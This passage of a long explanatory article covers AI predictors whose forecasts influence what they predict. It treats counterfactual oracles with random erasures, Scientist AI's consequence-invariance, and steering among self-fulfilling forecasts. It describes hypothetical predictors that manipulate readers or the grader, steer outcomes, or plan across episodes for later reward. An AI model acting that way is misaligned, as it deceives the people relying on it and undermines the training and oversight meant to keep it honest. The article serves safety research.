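Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the prediction stayed hidden. When people saw it, a company earned 70% of its hidden-case profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from hidden cases, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the published ones. If every company comes up equally often, the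 formula implies that a perfectly trained network has a mean squared error of about 19 in the published cases. The self-consistent prediction for the company in the example would have been 10.5, which is much further than 7.8 from its hidden-case profit of 6.

The predictor can also choose what to forecast, if the scoring rule allows it. Suppose a supervisor asks which of two banks is more likely to suffer a run, and how likely the run is. The true probabilities are 0.01 and 0.30. Under squared error, the predictor would name the safer bank, because its expected score is −0.0099 for that bank and −0.21 for the riskier one. Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by building the score from an increasing convex function. With the square function, for example, the score for a stated probability o is 2oy − o², where y is 1 if the named bank suffers a run and 0 if not. An honest predictor then expects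 a score of 0.0001 for naming the safer bank and 0.09 for naming the riskier one.

### Cutting the arrows

A causal influence diagram has a node for each quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, use such diagrams to compare proposals for safe AI. In their diagram of a predictor whose answers people read, a path runs from the answer to the state of the world and on to the reward. The predictor can gain by steering the world only if both arrows on this path are present. The random draw always removes one of them:

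| Arrangement | Answer → world | World → reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring of published answers | Present | Present |
| Read mode: no erasure | Present | Cut |
| Reward mode: erasure | Cut | Present |

In read mode, the forecast may start a panic, but the reward is zero whether or not it does. The outcome determines the reward only in reward mode, when depositors have not seen the forecast.

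Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, which contains two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual one, and only the counterfactual copy has an arrow into the reward. This describes the objective exactly, but an engineer can't train on it directly, because after a month in which the newspaper printed the forecast, nobody knows whether there would have been a run without it. Random erasures solve this because the counterfactual actually happens in the few months when the forecast is erased.

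*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) simulates the erasures instead of carrying them out, so readers always get an answer. A learned model estimates how people will respond to whatever text appears on a screen. A planner uses the model to simulate people looking at a blank screen, picks the answer that best fits the simulated outcome, and shows that answer on the real screen. At the bank, the planner would simulate a month without a forecast, find a run probability of 0.2 and display 0.20.

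The hard part is now the learned model, which has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, even though real people never see one. The model could learn the line 0.1 + 0.6p exactly from years of published forecasts without learning that the unread probability is 0.2, because no value of p stands for the absence of a forecast. In Holtman's framework, Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures are a kind of exploration that supplies the missing data.

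Holtman also suggests an easier source: occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. If the newspaper printed a forecast of the wheat harvest one month, depositors learned as little about the bank as they would have from a blank space. The comparison is fair only if those months were otherwise similar and nobody was expecting a forecast about the bank. If the model is wrong about the blank-screen case, there are no observations of a real blank screen to correct it.

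### The price of a scored forecast

At an erasure rate of 1%, an engineer who wants 1,000 scored forecasts has to ask about 100,000 questions. A service that makes one forecast a month for each of 100 banks would score one a month on average and take 83 years to reach 1,000. Raising the rate to 10% would shorten this to about eight years. At the 1% rate, the engineer would have to ask 299 questions for a 95% chance of scoring at least one forecast.

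The number of questions needed depends on the precision required. Estimating a probability of 0.2 with a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.16/0.01² = 1,600 scored cases, or 160,000 questions if one in 100 is scored. A predictor that has already learned from other data may need far fewer, because the scored cases only have to correct it. But it can't train on outcomes that follow published forecasts, however informative they may be. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, list this lost information as a drawback of the method, along with its expense and slowness.

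Each scored forecast must be withheld from its reader, whatever the erasure rate. If a bank supervisor could save $50,000 on average by reading a forecast in time, 1,000 training cases would cost $50 million in lost savings, whether the rate is 1% or 10%. The rate affects only how quickly the engineer collects the cases and the losses accumulate. Some months would be worse than the average. If the probability of a run is 0.2, about 200 of the 1,000 withheld forecasts would be for months in which a run happened.

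It is better to hide urgent answers less often and give their scores more weight than to exempt urgent questions from erasure altogether. With an exemption, the predictor would never train on urgent questions, and Christiano's guarantee that scored and used cases are alike would be lost. An engineer could hide 0.1% of urgent answers and multiply their scores by 1,000, while hiding 10% of routine answers and multiplying theirs by 10. An urgent question and a routine one would then count equally on average. But a few heavily weighted cases could make training erratic.

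Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions to share one erasure event, with the reward

R′ = I_E [S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)].

This reduces the number of draws but not the share of answers withheld, and a single erasure then withholds the whole batch. Long-range questions have another problem, which is that their answers must stay hidden until they are no longer useful. An answer about next year's bank failures, for example, has to stay hidden for a year before the automatic system can score it.

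### What readers do when the page is blank

The argument for the erasure scheme depends on the assumption that the content of a hidden answer has no effect on the outcome. That assumption fails if somebody responds to an erasure by asking again, or if another predictor publishes a similar answer. Alex Turner, commenting on Dai's post, pointed out that the grading system is also a physical object, and it does receive the answer. A predictor capable of manipulating people might also be capable of manipulating the grader. Dai replied that a grader that only stores a number and measures its distance from an independently produced label offers far less opportunity for manipulation than a human reader. Christiano added that gradient descent would not train a model towards hacking the grader. Both replies reduce the worry, but they depend on how securely the engineer builds the grader and on what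 the model learns.

Even a perfectly hidden answer may change events, because people can notice that it is missing. Suppose depositors are used to a monthly forecast, and a blank space on the front page alarms them enough to raise the probability of a run from 0.2 to 0.3. The predictor is right to report 0.3, since E(F | E) includes the effects of the erasure. But the blank page then affects ordinary months too, because printing a forecast of 0.3 makes the probability of a run 0.28, compared with 0.22 for a forecast of 0.2.

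The training signal is still blind in this case. The blank space looks the same whichever forecast it hides, so no forecast is rewarded for the panic. But the answer now describes a month in which a forecast is missing, rather than one in which nobody expected a forecast. The newspaper could weaken the effect by explaining the scheme to its readers beforehand.

People can get more helpful answers by deciding in advance what they will do after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, doctors test the treatment and feed the result to the grader. *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 announcement of a prize for good questions to put to such predictors, gives a more elaborate example. A funder wants to know which of a million research projects to support. The funder promises that, if the answer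 stays hidden, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. It then asks which team would most consistently outperform its rival. The promise makes the answer checkable, but the funder has to keep the promise each time an erasure occurs.

### The wrong-world objection

Heitzig rejects the hidden-answer question for a more basic reason. Anyone who reads "the probability of a run is 0.20, assuming nobody reads this" knows that the assumption is false, and they already knew when they asked that they would read the reply. Heitzig argues that the answer "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what readers come to believe. Armstrong had already conceded in the contest announcement that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers, since it concerns "another world, that we don't inhabit".

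How much this matters depends on the response function f. If q is the probability when nobody reads the forecast, publishing q gives an error of |f(q) − q|. This error is only 0.02 for the bank, but it is far larger for the earlier example of a road where f(p) = 1 − p. If a jam would have had probability 0.8 without a forecast, the predictor reports 0.8, drivers stay away, and the probability falls to 0.2. A driver who trusts the forecast then avoids a road that is probably clear.

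For some purposes, a predictor should forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Holtman observes that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that help prevent those dangers. Suppose a bank supervisor acts on private forecasts, and reading a forecast of p lowers the actual risk from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.5p. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.6, the supervisor intervenes firmly, and the risk falls to 0.3. The self-consistent forecast of 0.4 is accurate, but it is a worse warning because it prompts a weaker intervention and leaves the risk at 0.4.

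The objection is even weaker when people want the content of the answer rather than a forecast. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the best suggestions used the predictor to automate or speed up difficult human work, by asking what people would have achieved by doing it themselves. One entry was to ask for the best posts that would appear on a research forum in some future period if nobody saw the answer. After an erasure, the grader would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. Researchers who read the answer would presumably write something else, but the predicted posts would still be just as useful to them.

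Heitzig's objection is therefore strongest against forecasts that people use to coordinate, such as traffic reports and market prices, because their readers need to know what will happen after everyone has reacted. Readers who know the response function could correct the forecast themselves, but publishing the corrected forecast would start Morgenstern's regress. Heitzig instead uses an interval with the unread probability at one end and a self-consistent forecast at the other. For the bank, the interval would run from 0.20 to 0.25.

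### Hidden, absent or replaced

A predictor could forecast any of several imaginary worlds, including one in which nobody reads its answer. Rubi and Johannes compare that world with one in which the predictor doesn't exist and one in which a simpler predictor answers in its place.

Removing the predictor altogether may not solve the problem, because people who want forecasts would have a reason to build another, and the imagined world may soon contain a replacement whose answers people read. Ruling out all such machines may make that world too unlike ours to be informative. Rubi and Johannes suggest that it might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. Such machines are also hard to define, since many existing systems make predictions. Nobody knows how to train for this case, because an engineer can hide an answer at random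 but cannot arrange for 1% of questions to resolve in a world where predictors are impossible.

The replacement version avoids the vacuum by having a simple predictor with fixed outputs answer in place of the capable one, which forecasts what happens next. An engineer could train this by adapting the erasure procedure. On randomly chosen occasions, the newspaper prints the simple predictor's figure, and the grader scores the capable predictor's hidden forecast against the outcome. If the simple predictor always outputs 0.20, the probability of a run on those occasions is 0.22, so the capable predictor learns to report 0.22. In ordinary months, the newspaper prints the capable predictor's 0.22 and the probability becomes 0.232. The error falls from 0.020 to 0.012.

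| Imagined world | What depositors see | Forecast learned at the bank | Can an engineer train it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stays hidden | No forecast | 0.20 | Yes, by withholding answers at random |
| The predictor does not exist | No forecast, or one from another machine | Unknown | No known method |
| A simpler predictor answers | A forecast of 0.20 | 0.22 | Yes, by substituting forecasts at random |

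Substitution also reduces two drawbacks of erasure. Readers get a rough forecast instead of none, and they have no blank page to worry about. But the choice of substitute affects the result. Rubi and Johannes warn that letting the capable predictor influence that choice would be risky. An engineer might also want to replace the substitute each year with the previous year's capable predictor. The yearly forecasts would then follow the same path as repeated retraining, towards the self-consistent 0.25.

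### One question at a time

Shutting the predictor down with a reward of zero removes its incentive to steer outcomes only if nothing after the shutdown counts towards its reward. Armstrong's contest rules therefore require each predictor to run for a single episode. It answers, gets no further questions before the episode ends, receives its reward by then, and aims only to do well in that episode.

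A version of the bank example shows what could happen otherwise. Suppose a published forecast of 0.9 would lead the government to take over the bank, after which runs never occur, and the predictor maximises its total reward over many months. With an erasure rate of 1%, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.2 lowers its expected reward this month by 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.0049, because the forecast might be one of the hidden ones. If the newspaper prints the forecast, the takeover makes every later month perfectly predictable, which raises expected reward by 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 per month. After four months, the total gain exceeds the initial loss. This happens even though every reward still follows the formula R′ = I_E R and no published forecast receives any reward in its own month.

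Engineers can prevent this by computing each update from a single scored forecast, so that no forecast gets credit for later months. But a learning algorithm that looks only at the current episode may still favour predictors that plan ahead. Ofer, a commenter on Dai's post, gave the example of an algorithm that leaves the model unchanged after a successful episode and replaces all its parameters with random ones after a failed episode. After a very long run, the surviving model will probably be one whose behaviour also leads to success in future episodes, if such a model exists.

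Christiano answered that this algorithm optimises total performance, although it checks only one episode at a time. He said most commonly used algorithms are known to converge at least roughly on the best reward within each episode. He knew of no mechanical test for telling the two kinds of algorithm apart. He suggested asking, for each algorithm, whether a predictor that raises its own future rewards would be more likely to survive training.

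## Training on a fixed record of the past

Erasure ensures that nobody has read a scored forecast. An archive of bank histories gives the same protection if it ends before the predictor produces its first output, because an output cannot affect an earlier outcome. Nobody has to go without a forecast, and an archive of 1,000 banks supplies 1,000 scored cases for every month it covers.

The archive contains no record of the predictor's own effects. If nobody published forecasts in those years, the predictor learns to report 0.20, as a counterfactual oracle would, and the archive has no data on what happens after the newspaper prints that figure.

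Training on old data also doesn't make the whole procedure blind. An engineer might train several predictors on the archive, print each one's forecasts in the newspaper for a few years, and keep the one with the lowest loss. That choice brings back the influence term, even though none of the predictors trained on an outcome it had caused. A complete design therefore has to cover where the data come from, how engineers choose between predictors, and how a predictor learns about its own effects.

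### The Scientist AI Predictor

The most developed design of this kind is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal. LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and colleagues proposed the design in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, through definitions, requirements and theorems.

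The Predictor's record is a list of true statements. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs enter it as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a communication act, which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time. In Merton's story, the rumour about the Last National Bank would be recorded as "a depositor said that the bank was insolvent", which is true even though the bank was sound. The Predictor separately estimates, from all the evidence, whether the bank was insolvent. Old forecasts are also recorded as communication acts, so the record can show what people did after reading them.

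The training target is a Bayesian posterior. Let P₀ be the prior, which gives the probability of every statement before anyone looks at the record, and let Dₙ be a record of n statements. The posterior is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability of y given x and everything in the record. Q(y | x) is the Predictor's answer to the same question. Training minimises an objective J(Q), which is zero if Q matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise.

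A small example shows how a posterior can include the effects of forecasts. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to two causal models of the bank. In one, depositors ignore published forecasts and the probability of a run is always 0.2. In the other, a published forecast p makes the probability 0.1 + 0.6p. The archive contains 100 months in which a newspaper columnist printed a forecast of 0.5, and runs followed in 40 of them. The first model gives each of those runs a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.4. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore

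(0.4/0.2)⁴⁰ × (0.6/0.8)⁶⁰ ≈ 35,000,

so the posterior favours the second model by about 35,000 to 1. It implies that publishing 0.9 would make the probability of a run about 0.64, although nobody has ever published that figure.

If the newspaper then prints 0.9 and a panic follows, Dₙ does not change, so neither Pₙ nor any predictor's loss changes. Later training runs may use a larger record that includes the panic, which raises other problems.

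In the full design, the prior covers every causal model that can be written as a computer program, with more weight on shorter programs. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so the Predictor can only approximate it. The posterior may also be wrong if the record is thin or the prior is poor. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest because it is meant to report this posterior regardless of what the report might cause, and they accept that an honest answer can be mistaken.

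### Rewards that the design forbids

Bengio and colleagues also explicitly forbid training from rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting predictors for the downstream effects of their answers. The ban covers the objective, the rule for updating the Predictor and the choice among its saved versions, so it excludes the trial in the newspaper. Engineers may compare versions only on measures computed from the record.

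The ban also covers simulated effects. Suppose a predictor has learned from the archive how depositors respond to forecasts. An engineer could then train it further by having it announce a figure, simulating the depositors' response and scoring the figure against the simulated month. With policy gradients, this would teach the predictor to announce 0, just as training on real depositors would. All the real data would still be older than the predictor. A fixed record therefore doesn't guarantee a blind signal if the training software can simulate new outcomes.

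An engineer may not train the Predictor to avoid forecasts that start bank runs, even though the aim is good, because that too would select predictors by the effects of their answers. In this design, separate software queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if a given answer is released, and withholds the answer if that probability is too high. People can inspect this software's rule, whereas a preference learned in training might be hidden in the Predictor's parameters.

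LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses an analogy to explain what the ban is meant to prevent. A Brazilian footballer who has to predict the result of his own World Cup match can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. The Predictor could similarly make its answers come true by influencing the people who read them, but under the ban it gains nothing in training by doing so.

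### Asking what a forecast would do

A predictor that is never rewarded for its effects may still be able to forecast them. LawZero's design depends on this, because the software that withholds dangerous answers needs estimates of what each answer would cause. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes how an engineer can ask for such a forecast. The engineer asks how probable an event would be if the Predictor were to output a given figure q, while acknowledging that the Predictor might actually give another answer.

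In symbols, the question is

Q(run | do(output = q)).

The operator "do" comes from the mathematics of causation, where it means setting a quantity from outside instead of observing it. The difference matters because a forecast is normally evidence about what caused it. Suppose that 10% of the banks in the archive were weak, and that the columnist printed alarms for 90% of the weak banks and 10% of the sound ones. Half of the banks that received an alarm were then weak, so a reader who sees the columnist's alarm should raise the probability that the bank is weak from 10% to 50%. But if an editor prints an alarm about a bank chosen at random, that probability stays at 10%. Depositors may still panic, because they react to the alarm and don't know how the editor chose the bank.

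Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat its own published answers like the editor's alarm. An instruction of the form do(output = q) may change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. Without this rule, the Predictor might treat its own forecast of 0.9 as evidence that the bank was already weak. They credit the approach to *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2021 paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues.

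The second half of the requirement concerns learning. When training software works through the consequences of a published answer, no learning signal may pass back through that answer to the Predictor. The bank shows why a question about a fixed q satisfies this. Let r be the Predictor's reply to the question of how likely a run would be if it output q. The expected squared-error loss of the reply is

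(r − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)),

and its derivative with respect to r is 2(r − f(q)). There is no influence term, because q came with the question and the reply r doesn't change it. The best reply is f(q) for every q, including values that the Predictor would never choose to publish. A fully trained Predictor would answer 0.10 for q = 0, 0.25 for q = 0.25 and 0.64 for q = 0.9. If asked about a month in which it published nothing, it would answer 0.20.

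The equation f(q) = q may have several solutions or none. The training target is still unambiguous, because each question about a given q has one correct answer. But it is harder to decide later which figure to publish, and the design leaves that decision to software outside the Predictor.

The answers to these questions are outputs too. A newspaper could print them all, and depositors would react. Bengio and colleagues therefore define their language in layers. The first layer contains ordinary statements about the world, and each later layer adds statements about the published answers to questions in the layer before it. An engineer can then ask about the effect of publishing any answer, including an answer about the effect of publishing another one.

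Making the answers accurate is much harder. In the erasure scheme, the engineer regularly sees what happens when a forecast stays hidden. A record that predates the Predictor contains no month in which the Predictor published anything, so its answers about its own influence must come from similar cases. The columnist example works only if depositors respond to the Predictor as they did to the columnist. If they trust the Predictor more, the true response function could be steeper. Bengio and colleagues make the assumption explicit by requiring that every future event follow a causal mechanism already at work somewhere in the past. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these questions accurately is an open problem.

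Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes, and adding the results to the record. At the bank, an engineer could print randomly chosen figures about fifty small branches and see how depositors react. The Predictor would not have produced any of those figures, so the outcomes would still not be effects of its outputs.

### Reshuffling the future

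The ban refers to signals that exist "because of" consequences, a phrase too vague for a proof. Bengio and colleagues look for a mathematical property that a preference for certain outcomes would violate. They reason that swapping two futures should not affect a process that has no preference between them. The swap must be fair, meaning that it exchanges only futures the prior treats alike and leaves the past unchanged.

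Let Ω be the set of all possible worlds, each of which is a complete history. A reshuffling σ moves every world to the place of some world, with no two going to the same place. It is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E, so that the prior gives an event the same probability before and after the move.
- Every world ω has the same past as σ(ω). The past includes the record and anything that could have caused part of it, while the Predictor's published answers belong to the future.

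A reshuffling also acts on statements. If y is true in certain worlds, σy is a statement that is true in exactly the worlds to which σ moves them. The reshuffled predictor σQ answers each question as Q would answer the reshuffled question:

(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Bengio and colleagues then define consequence-invariance for a predictor, an objective and a training process. In each case, the condition must hold for every admissible σ.

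| Applied to | Condition |
|---|---|
| A predictor Q | σQ = Q |
| An objective J | J(σQ) = J(Q) for every Q |
| A training process ν | ν(σQₜ \| σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ \| Qₜ₋₁) |

In the last row, ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that one update turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ. If training is consequence-invariant, an update is just as likely to turn the reshuffled version of Qₜ₋₁ into the reshuffled version of Qₜ.

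The March 2026 overview by Fornasiere and colleagues required both the learned predictor and each update to it to be invariant. The later paper requires only the objective and the training process to be invariant. A predictor with random starting parameters makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly fail the condition in the first row, and a partly trained one may fail it too.

Two coin tosses illustrate the first condition. Suppose the newspaper has printed 0.25, and a run will happen only if two fair coins, not yet tossed, both land heads. Turning over the second coin is an admissible reshuffling, because the coins are fair and the past stays the same. It moves the worlds with a run to worlds where the first coin lands heads and the second tails, so an invariant predictor must give "a run" the same probability as "heads, then tails". The same argument applies to the first coin, so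 all four combinations must get the same probability. If these probabilities add up to 1, each must be 0.25, which is the correct probability of a run.

The condition "if they add up to 1" is essential. A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is also invariant, since reshuffling the questions doesn't change its answers. Invariance prevents a predictor from favouring some futures over others in certain ways, but it doesn't make the predictor accurate.

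### Why the posterior has no favourite future

Training aims at the posterior, so the posterior itself had better be invariant. Bengio and colleagues prove that it is. The record Dₙ belongs to the past, and σ doesn't alter the past, so σDₙ = Dₙ. For any question,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy ∧ σx ∧ σDₙ) / P₀(σx ∧ σDₙ)

= P₀(σ(y ∧ x ∧ Dₙ)) / P₀(σ(x ∧ Dₙ))

= P₀(y ∧ x ∧ Dₙ) / P₀(x ∧ Dₙ)

= Pₙ(y | x),

where ∧ means "and". The first line is the definition of conditional probability, with σDₙ written in place of Dₙ. The second uses the fact that moving the worlds where several statements are all true is the same as moving the worlds for each statement and taking the overlap. The third holds because σ preserves the prior.

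The proof does not require a sensible prior or a representative record, so it holds even when the posterior is badly mistaken. The posterior must still assign equal probability to futures that were equally probable under the prior and fit the record equally well.

### A walk that forecasts can push

The bank example has only one self-consistent forecast, so an accurate predictor cannot steer the outcome. Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to study a case with many self-consistent forecasts, where an accurate predictor can steer. A marker starts at position 0 on a line and moves one place right or left at each step. Before each step, the Predictor publishes a probability q that the marker will move right. The true probability is then q, except that it never falls below 0.25 or rises above 0.75.

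Every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore comes true. A predictor could bring the marker to position 10 and keep it nearby by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker is left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it is right of 10. Anyone who compared the forecasts with the marker's steps would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

Now consider a mirror reshuffling, which turns every future step to the right into a step to the left and every published forecast q into 1 − q. It leaves the past alone, because the marker starts at 0. It also preserves the prior, provided that the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

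Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

at every position z. In other words, its forecasts of a step to the right at z and at −z must add up to 1. If b(z) is the amount by which the forecast at z exceeds one half, this means that b(−z) = −b(z). Any push to the right on one side comes with an equal push to the left at the mirror position.

The table gives the probability of a step to the right that four different predictors would publish.

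| Position | Steers to 10 | Steers to 0 | Steers to 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | Does not steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Invariant? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Steering to 10 fails because the forecasts at 5 and −5 add up to 1.5. To reach an off-centre target from both sides, a predictor has to push to the right at both positions, which the mirror condition forbids.

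The same reshuffling shows that an objective favouring position 10 is not consequence-invariant. Suppose the objective penalises predictors by the distance between the marker's final position and 10. The predictor that steers to 10 would have a lower loss than its mirror image, which steers to −10, although the two are equally accurate. This violates J(σQ) = J(Q). Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that an objective can't be consequence-invariant if it rewards a predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable futures. They call this an argument, not a theorem.

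In a variant of the example, the positions form a circle, and a random draw after deployment decides where the marker starts. Every rotation of the circle is an admissible reshuffling, so an invariant predictor must publish the same forecast at every position and can't steer the marker to any particular one. With invariance under rotations alone, the predictor could still forecast 0.75 everywhere and send the marker around the circle repeatedly in one direction.

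### What the symmetry leaves open

The second column of forecasts in the table shows the first weakness that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a predictor may steer towards a target that the reshuffling leaves in place. Here the target is 0, where the marker stood at deployment, so an invariant predictor could resist any change from the starting position. The third column also shows a problem. That predictor favours neither 10 nor −10, but it reliably drives the marker away from the middle and towards one of them. People affected by the outcome might care more about the move away from the middle than about which side the marker ends up on.

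The protection grows with the number of admissible reshufflings, which depends on the prior. In the walk, the mirror reshuffling was admissible only because the prior treated all forecasts as equally likely. Suppose instead that the prior assigns probability 1 to the published forecasts being those that steer to 10. These forecasts come true, so they match the posterior, which the proof shows is invariant. A predictor that steers to 10 is therefore invariant under this prior. The mirror reshuffling is no longer admissible, because it would turn a set of worlds with prior probability 1 into a set with prior probability 0. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no definition satisfied by the posterior can be independent of the prior.

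They therefore want a broad, neutral prior, and their analysis assumes that no one has chosen the records to make the posterior steer events. They think such tampering would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. The difficulty is easier to accept for a huge, varied record than for a small one whose contents a few people control.

Invariance also places no constraint on an event that the past already determines, since every admissible reshuffling leaves it unchanged. A reshuffling constrains the Predictor only if someone can express the reshuffled statements as questions. "Heads, then tails" is easy to write down, but the reshuffled counterpart of a bank run, in a world with millions of interacting causes, might take more words than the Predictor accepts. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection remains when question length is limited.

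For similar reasons, nobody can certify the property by testing a finished predictor from outside. To prove a violation, a tester must find an admissible reshuffling and a pair of corresponding questions with different answers. Failing to find a violation shows little, because the set of reshufflings is vast and most are hard to describe. Even a proven violation might not indicate steering, since ordinary errors are often lopsided. Bengio and colleagues present the definition as a specification, and hope engineers can satisfy it through the design of the objective.

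An objective that averages over questions is unchanged by reshuffling the predictor if the questions are balanced. Suppose J is the average gap between the predictor Q and the posterior Pₙ over training questions, and that the engineer asks each question exactly as often as its reshuffled versions. The posterior gives the same answer to all versions of a question, so reshuffling the predictor only rearranges the terms of the average, and J(σQ) = J(Q). The argument fails if the engineer asks about bank runs far more often than about equally probable mirror events. The calculation also covers only the objective, whereas Bengio and colleagues say that balanced questions make the whole of training consequence-invariant. One of two mirror-image predictors may be easier for a neural network to represent, in which case the network's updates would not be symmetric between them.

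How the formal condition relates to the plain-language ban is also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to satisfy the ban, which is to split the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; ⊥Q_past).

The first part fits the Predictor's beliefs about the past, including its beliefs about causal mechanisms, to the record. The second part trains its answers about the future to follow from those beliefs, while a stop-gradient, marked ⊥, holds the beliefs constant. At the bank, the Predictor would learn from the archive how strongly depositors react, then use that figure to answer questions about next month. Errors in those answers could not change the figure. Bengio and colleagues have not worked out whether this construction also meets the formal condition. They show that the formal condition excludes one typical way of breaking the ban, but leave the exact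 relationship for future work.

They also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the bound depends on further assumptions, and consequence-invariance only makes one of them more plausible.

### What exists so far

The 2026 paper specifies the Predictor but does not build it. It lists requirements for the training objective and for sorting text into facts and communication acts, but gives no finished training procedure or complete sorting algorithm. Its claims about accuracy assume that there is enough data and computing power, and that the Predictor interprets questions as people intend them. Bengio and colleagues propose ways to test the last assumption, such as checking whether a question gets the same answer after it is paraphrased or translated.

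The Predictor is supposed to start from random parameters and train only on the sorted record. Most developers would start with an existing language model, which already encodes a great deal of knowledge. The design gives up this advantage because ordinary language models have learned to imitate people, including people with goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that an experiment could start with a language model and retrain it by their method, to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately.

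In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. At the end of November, LawZero's research page listed no experiment with a trained Predictor, but the page was incomplete, since it also omitted the 2026 paper on the Predictor. The one experimental study it described tested whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from the same month, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a system that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

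## Choosing among several forecasts that would each come true

A blind signal rewards a forecast for matching the probability that results from issuing it, and several forecasts can match equally well. When the response function crosses the diagonal more than once, each crossing is a self-consistent forecast, and the predictor's choice among them helps determine what happens.

Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks a predictor how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. A confident forecast attracts money and effort, while a bleak one drives them away. If the predictor declines to answer, the probability of success is 0.4. If it announces p, the probability becomes

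f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

| Announced forecast p | Probability of success, f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 each come true if announced. The matching term is zero at all three, so a blind signal doesn't favor any of them, but the founder has a strong reason to prefer 0.9.

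*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same problem with share prices. A model forecasts a fall, its readers sell, and the price falls. The paper argues that a model choosing among such forecasts is selecting its outputs to influence the world, in a direction nobody asked for. People might refuse to go along with a forecast of disaster, but this only favours futures that look good to the forecast's readers. A forecast that looks bad can still come true if each reader gains by acting on it, as a shareholder does by selling before the others.

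People sometimes want a forecast to settle which outcome occurs, but someone still has to decide how to pick the forecast. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) studies people who would all benefit from spreading out their use of a facility. The paper proves that a self-fulfilling forecast of total use exists in its model and can lead them to one equilibrium, where each person's choice is best given what the others do.

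### Where training happens to start

With ordinary gradient updates, the final forecast depends on the starting point, as it did for the curved bank. Here the tipping point is 0.8, where the response function is steeper than the diagonal, so corrections push the forecast away from 0.8. On average, a predictor that starts at 0.79 moves down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.81 moves up to 0.9.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than optimising the choice for some goal. But an accidental choice can still favour one outcome. Suppose the predictor forecasts the success of a series of similar startups, one after another, with the step size of 0.1 used earlier. From 0.9, a single failure lowers the forecast to 0.72, and later updates tend to lower it further, to 0.1. From 0.1, it takes seven successes in a row to raise the forecast above 0.8. With a step size of 0.01, a failure lowers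 the forecast only from 0.9 to 0.882. An engineer who chose the larger step to speed up training could unintentionally make failure the usual outcome.

A predictor may also arrive at one of these forecasts through internal revision. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical predictor that has little information about itself except that its forecasts always seem to come true. If it revises its forecasts for consistency, it can reach a self-consistent one without a detailed model of itself. For the startup, it would revise a forecast of 0.4 to 0.31, then 0.23, then 0.17, and so on towards 0.1.

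### The least uncertain outcome

An engineer could instead have the predictor announce the self-consistent forecast with the best expected score, G(p). This rules out 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between others always scores worse than at least one of them. The reason is that G is strictly convex. Since 0.8 is one eighth of 0.1 plus seven eighths of 0.9,

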